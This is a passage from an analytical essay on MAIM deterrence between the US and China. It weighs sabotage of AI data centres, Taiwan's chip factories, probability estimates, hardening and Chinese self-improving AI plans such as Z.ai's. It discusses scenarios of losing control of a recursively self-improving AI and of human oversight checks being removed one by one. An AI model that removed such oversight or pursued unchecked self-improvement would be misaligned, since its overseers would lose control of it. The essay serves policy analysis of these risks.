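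A fast recursion would make sabotage harder, because Beijing can escalate gradually only if it has time to try a mild attack and wait for Washington's response. It could do this several times during a recursion that lasted a year, but if the recursion took days or weeks, as Abecassis fears, it would have to start with a severe attack or give up. Mazarr argues that the United States could prevent the attack altogether if it reached superintelligence before Beijing struck.

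Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years. If it turned out to be faster, they would have states use inspections to agree on earlier red lines. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, such as limits on advanced chipmaking or on how much computing power a state may concentrate in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but Beijing would then have to threaten war over a danger that was further off and less certain. A slow recursion would also be a problem for MAIM. Delaney notes that it might never give the US a decisive lead, in which case Beijing would have less reason to interrupt it.

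### Taiwan as a target

Beijing might target Taiwan's chip factories instead of the United States itself. The journalist Robert Wright raises this possibility in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, an essay setting out his doubts about *Superintelligence Strategy*. US export controls keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips made in Taiwan, except on a kind of black market. Before the controls, invading Taiwan would probably have cut off China's own supply, but now China has less to lose. Wright argues that if the US seemed clearly closer to human-level AI, disabling the factories could become a Chinese goal in its own right.

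Hendrycks and Schmidt recognize part of this problem. In their Time essay they call American reliance on Taiwan's chips "a glaring vulnerability".

The factories would suit a saboteur because they are few, close to China and outside the United States. But destroying them would stop only the supply of new chips, and existing data centres would keep running. That might cripple a project years from completion, while a recursion already under way could continue. Destroying the factories would also probably mean a war over Taiwan. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres in the US would seem less outlandish once such a war had started, so serious sabotage of American AI may be most likely in a war that began for other reasons.

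Wright also suspects that China finds the chip controls, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang all support, more threatening than Washington realizes. MAIM can be stable only if each government understands fairly well what frightens the other, and Wright thinks the US has historically been very bad at this. Washington could cross a Chinese red line without noticing, especially if the line is vague.

### Delaney's estimate

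Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that Beijing will expect near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence. If Beijing does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

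The result is sensitive to each figure. Someone who accepted Delaney's other figures but put the chance of sabotage at 30 percent would get about 13 percent overall.

Delaney says he treats the three claims as "largely independent", but he also says that the third affects the second, because China may be less likely to attack if it expects the US to escalate. Multiplying the figures is still valid, since each later figure already assumes that the earlier events have happened. But changing one figure without adjusting the others can give the wrong result. Suppose Washington promises severe retaliation, and the chance of its backing down falls from 60 to 30 percent. On its own, this change also gives about 13 percent. If the promise also lowered Beijing's chance of carrying out effective sabotage to 40 percent, the result would be about 8 percent.

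Delaney's figures also imply, though he does not dwell on it, that for every three cases in which MAIM works as he defines it, there are about two in which China has attacked and the US presses on. The danger of war is greatest in those cases. The ratio follows from the 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that Beijing is alarmed and delays the US by six months. Out of every 100 cases, that is 42, and Washington refuses to back down in about 17 of them.

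### Staying vulnerable or building resilience

Mueller groups ways to avert such attacks into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and reassuring the attacker. In the illustration, protection makes sabotage less likely to work, threats increase the harm Beijing expects to suffer in response, and reassurance reduces the loss it expects sabotage to prevent.

The US would find it difficult to reassure Beijing, because a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could break any earlier promise. Delaney suggests that the US could write specifications that forbid its models from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without that rule. He doubts that Washington would constrain itself that much.

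The sharper disagreement is over whether to protect AI projects from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against heavy hardening and want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable to each other". Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND recommend nearly the opposite for the US in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Mazarr similarly proposes hidden, dispersed and hardened facilities, and adds formal promises by the US and China not to attack each other's AI. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because peace then rested on weapons that could survive a first strike.

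How Beijing would respond to a well-protected American project depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small and uneven advances, none of which would give one country absolute power. In that case Beijing could tolerate the project. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, protection would take away Beijing's means of stopping a monopoly, and Beijing might attack before the defences were finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

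US projects may be hard to keep vulnerable to sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that a balance based on sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see in and interfere. American companies have their own reasons to keep out criminals and competitors, and improving their security also makes spying and sabotage harder for Beijing, whatever Washington decides about MAIM.

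## Whether Beijing would hold back its own project

For MAIM to work, the threat of American sabotage would also have to persuade Beijing to stop a Chinese bid for superintelligence. "Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that it would by applying the same reasoning to every state. It says a state can expect its AI project to fail if any rival finds the risk unacceptable, because that rival will disable it. China's leaders should therefore expect the same of their own project and hesitate to pursue it.

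"Superintelligence Strategy" gives no separate account of what Beijing wants. Its chart of how a superintelligence project might end covers only an American project, to which Beijing objects. The two countries are plausibly alike in physical vulnerability, since a large data centre is hard to hide or bury in either. But a threat also has to outweigh how much its target wants superintelligence, and that could easily differ between Beijing and Washington. Washington must also be able to see a Chinese project before it can threaten it, which Arnold's work on observation suggests would be difficult.

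"Superintelligence Strategy" itself gives a reason to doubt that a threatened state would hold back. It recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. A government willing to risk human extinction would probably not stop its project for fear of losing some data centres.

### The Party's interest in control

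American threats would matter less if the Communist Party had its own reason to avoid superintelligence, and the obvious one is fear for its rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not make this argument, but one can build it from Chen Yixin's *Qiushi* essay on the risks of AI, which described the danger of an AI that nobody can control. A Party that already sees deepfakes as a threat to its rule should worry far more about that danger.

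Chen does not take that step, however. He fears hostile people who use AI, and a government can respond to them with closer supervision and better AI of its own.

The case that Beijing would not hold back draws on one sentence in the paper. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime", referring to any state that gains a strategic monopoly and not naming China. Still, permanent rule is presumably worth more to a party that intends never to leave office than to a government that expects to lose an election eventually. On this view, Beijing has a motive for seeking superintelligence that Washington lacks.

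Both arguments could be right about different kinds of AI. Obedient AI helps the Party watch and censor people, and AI endangers the Party's rule when it stops obeying. The Party would then want to develop AI as far as it could while keeping control, and it might misjudge how far that was. This gives it a good reason to supervise Chinese developers closely, but a weaker reason to stop them. The restraint is also fragile. If Chinese researchers convinced their leaders that they could keep a superintelligence obedient, the Party would still want to build one and would lose this reason to hold back.

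### When stopping costs as much as sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND objected that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked. Since the losses would be about the same, the state might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply to critics.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 units to Beijing, and a Chinese project has a 20 percent chance of surviving American sabotage and succeeding. Beijing gets nothing if it stops or if sabotage ends the project. Carrying on is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. Even if better sabotage cut the chance of success to 1 percent, carrying on would be worth 1 unit, which is still more than stopping.

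The threat deters Beijing only if a failed attempt costs it something on top of the programme. Beijing should stop if

(chance of failure) × (extra cost of failure) > (chance of success) × (value of success).

With a 20 percent chance of success, the extra cost has to be more than 25 units, because 0.8 × 25 = 20. The figure changes a great deal with the quality of the sabotage:

| Chance that the project succeeds despite sabotage | Extra cost needed to deter Beijing |
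|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 2% | 2 |

A small additional loss is enough to make Beijing hold back its project if sabotage nearly always works, but the loss may have to be as large as the gain from superintelligence if sabotage mostly causes delays, as Abecassis expects.

A government that stops voluntarily keeps its chips and engineers and can put them to work in industry, whereas a physical attack might destroy the chips. China is short of advanced chips, so the RAND analysis goes a little too far in claiming that a government loses essentially the same either way. Sanctions or a wider conflict would hurt Beijing much more. But a wider conflict would also hurt the United States, so Beijing might not believe that Washington would risk one.

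The example also assumes that nobody else builds superintelligence if Beijing stops. Suppose the US would carry on, and that an American monopoly would do China 100 units of harm. Success would then spare China that harm as well as bring the original gain, so it would be worth 200 units, and the extra loss needed to deter Beijing would double from 25 to 50. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues more generally that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is constrained too (Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*). Continuing the American project would therefore make American threats less effective at deterring a Chinese one.

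Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if no attack came, leaving less for research. "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that a data centre deep underground can take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals can tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, to push the state towards safer ones. If the state still hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, its rivals at least learn what it intends.

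The expense of hardening might not be enough to deter Beijing from its own project, because hardening would raise the chance of success. If success were worth 100 units, and spending 10 units on protection raised its chance from 20 to 40 percent, the expected gain would be 20 units. Hardening would also slow the project, however, and the lost years could matter in a race.

The point about safer methods is stronger because it gives Beijing a third option. Suppose a Chinese programme that avoided recursion would be worth 30 units and Washington would leave it alone. Beijing should prefer that to a 20 percent chance of 100 units. This option would require both governments to agree on what counts as recursion, and Beijing would have to trust Washington not to attack the safer programme too.

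### China's first bomb

"Superintelligence Strategy" cites Burr and Richelson's history of the period from 1960 to 1964, when American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme. The US did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the episode to show that fear of a rising rival can lead governments to consider preventive action. But the government in this case decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. This counts against the paper's confident prediction that states "will act" to disable threatening AI projects.

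China's pursuit of its first atomic bomb is a poor test of whether a threat would restrain Beijing. American officials were debating an attack among themselves and had not set Beijing a red line, so China's decision to go ahead does not mean that it defied one. Washington would also have a stronger reason to attack a superintelligence project, because a superintelligence might neutralize the American nuclear arsenal and one Chinese bomb could not. But China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which it could not do then. This case cannot settle which difference matters more, and neither can American action against Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to MAIM, because Iran had no nuclear weapons either.

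### Chinese plans for self-improving AI

Chinese companies are now openly working towards AI self-improvement, which Hendrycks and Khoja suggest as a red line. In September 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised $5 billion and said it would spend about 60 percent on its next models and a "self-training system", according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026). That 60 percent also covers computing infrastructure, so less will go to self-improvement itself.

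The company's stock exchange filing defines what it calls "fully self-training", as QbitAI's (量子位) *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* explains. Each new generation of Z.ai's GLM models would train in environments that the previous generation had built. The plan has three parts:

- Models would generate much of their own training data by playing against each other and checking the results, with people inspecting samples.
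- AI agents would turn real-world tasks into exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that mark the answers.
- Models would improve the software that trains and runs them.

Z.ai has begun using its models to improve its own software. Tang Jie, its co-founder, announced that one of them had tripled the throughput of the system that serves it in two weeks, according to ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). In one case, an AI agent traced a bottleneck in the code and cut the time lost to a data transfer from over 30 percent to under 1 percent. Tang said that Z.ai was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that the smallest such loop already existed. People still set the goals, designed the feedback and reviewed every high-risk change.

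Those human checks put Z.ai's work outside the definition of an intelligence recursion, which requires full autonomy. But the company could remove them one at a time, and it would be hard to say which removal crossed the line. "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by other Chinese researchers from leading universities and technology companies, sets out five stages towards AI that improves itself without human intervention (CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026)). Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports.

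The people involved know that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous. Li reports that Tang expects it to create new risks for human oversight. But Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American solutions to hard alignment and security problems. That assumption would be risky for a company that started recursive self-improvement before the Americans had found those solutions.

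These plans show what Chinese companies do when no MAIM threat exists, so they are not evidence that MAIM has failed. Z.ai's intentions are also easier for Washington to learn about than those of a secret state project would be, because the company described them in a public filing.

### New laws and the Trump–Xi talks

Beijing has been preparing to regulate these companies more closely. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could cover how companies train models as well as how they sell them, and any limit on self-improvement would have to apply to training. But the agency announced only a plan to set standards, not a limit on self-improvement. The plan fits the Party's desire to control AI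 and would make sense without any American talk of sabotage.

Official talks with Washington on AI safety had also resumed after a two-year gap, but Beijing was wary of them. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke wanted the talks kept separate from the economic contest, with the modest aim of letting each side see what the other feared.

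By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting (Atlantic Council, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). Xi then visited the White House, where AI was among the subjects for discussion (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). On 26 September, the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue and hold the next session in November (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

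Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. A rule about military decisions would not limit how either country trains its models, and nobody has said what the other guardrails would be. The talks suggest that Beijing will discuss AI risks with Washington, but they are not yet evidence that it will make any concessions.

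### What might bring restraint

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) makes the most hopeful argument, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Matt Sheehan, by contrast, told Thompson that the "prisoner's dilemma" between the two countries is real. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

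Which description fits depends largely on how likely each government thinks it is to lose control of its AI. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 units, losing control is worth −300, and both sides stopping is worth 0. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 30 percent expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 units from being the only one to race, so it would rather both sides stopped. At 5 percent it expects to gain 80 units and would rather race. At 25 percent it would be indifferent. Chinese leaders would have to be very worried about loss of control to find restraint rational for this reason alone, and one sentence in *Qiushi* does not show that they are.

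Even two worried governments would need a way to check on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because each side would suspect the other of secret work and because militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid. Wagman thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect Beijing to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. They therefore recommend that Washington be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual agreement. The advantage over a maiming attack is that Washington can offer to lift the pressure if Beijing agrees. Stopping would then leave China better off than carrying on, an incentive the RAND authors say MAIM lacks.

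Restricting chips is the obvious way to slow China down, but that threat may be weakening. Tang says that Z.ai now runs its models for customers on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. But he also complains of limited memory, slow connections between chips, immature software and documentation so poor that engineers often have to guess, so American chips would still help his company considerably. The harder problem is that a pause would preserve the existing gap, and it isn't clear why Beijing would accept second place under pressure if it refuses to accept it freely. An agreement would probably have to let China catch up somewhat.

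Mazarr wants a different kind of restraint, in which the US and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. He doesn't ask Beijing to stop developing AI, and he expects the US to keep investing so that it doesn't fall behind. His plan is reasonable if superintelligence arrives gradually, as he expects. But if a recursion can produce a sudden monopoly, the plan would protect a Chinese project from attack just when Washington most wanted to stop it.

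Sceptics suspect that Beijing would use any agreement to slow the Americans while it caught up. Thompson often hears AI experts say that America cannot slow down because China will not. China does have an incentive to seek a pause that only the US observed, which would help it as much as sabotage that caused the same delay, without the risk of war. Beijing does not need to ask for one, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development by early October. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagines Xi telling Trump that if Americans are worried about their AI, they should do something about it themselves.

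However, China would gain little from an American pause if its companies relied on copying, because those that train on the answers of American models would soon have nothing new to learn from them. Z.ai's self-training plan could change this, because its models would produce more of their own data and exercises. If the plan works, an American pause would no longer slow Z.ai down, and Washington would have more reason to demand that Beijing restrain the company too.
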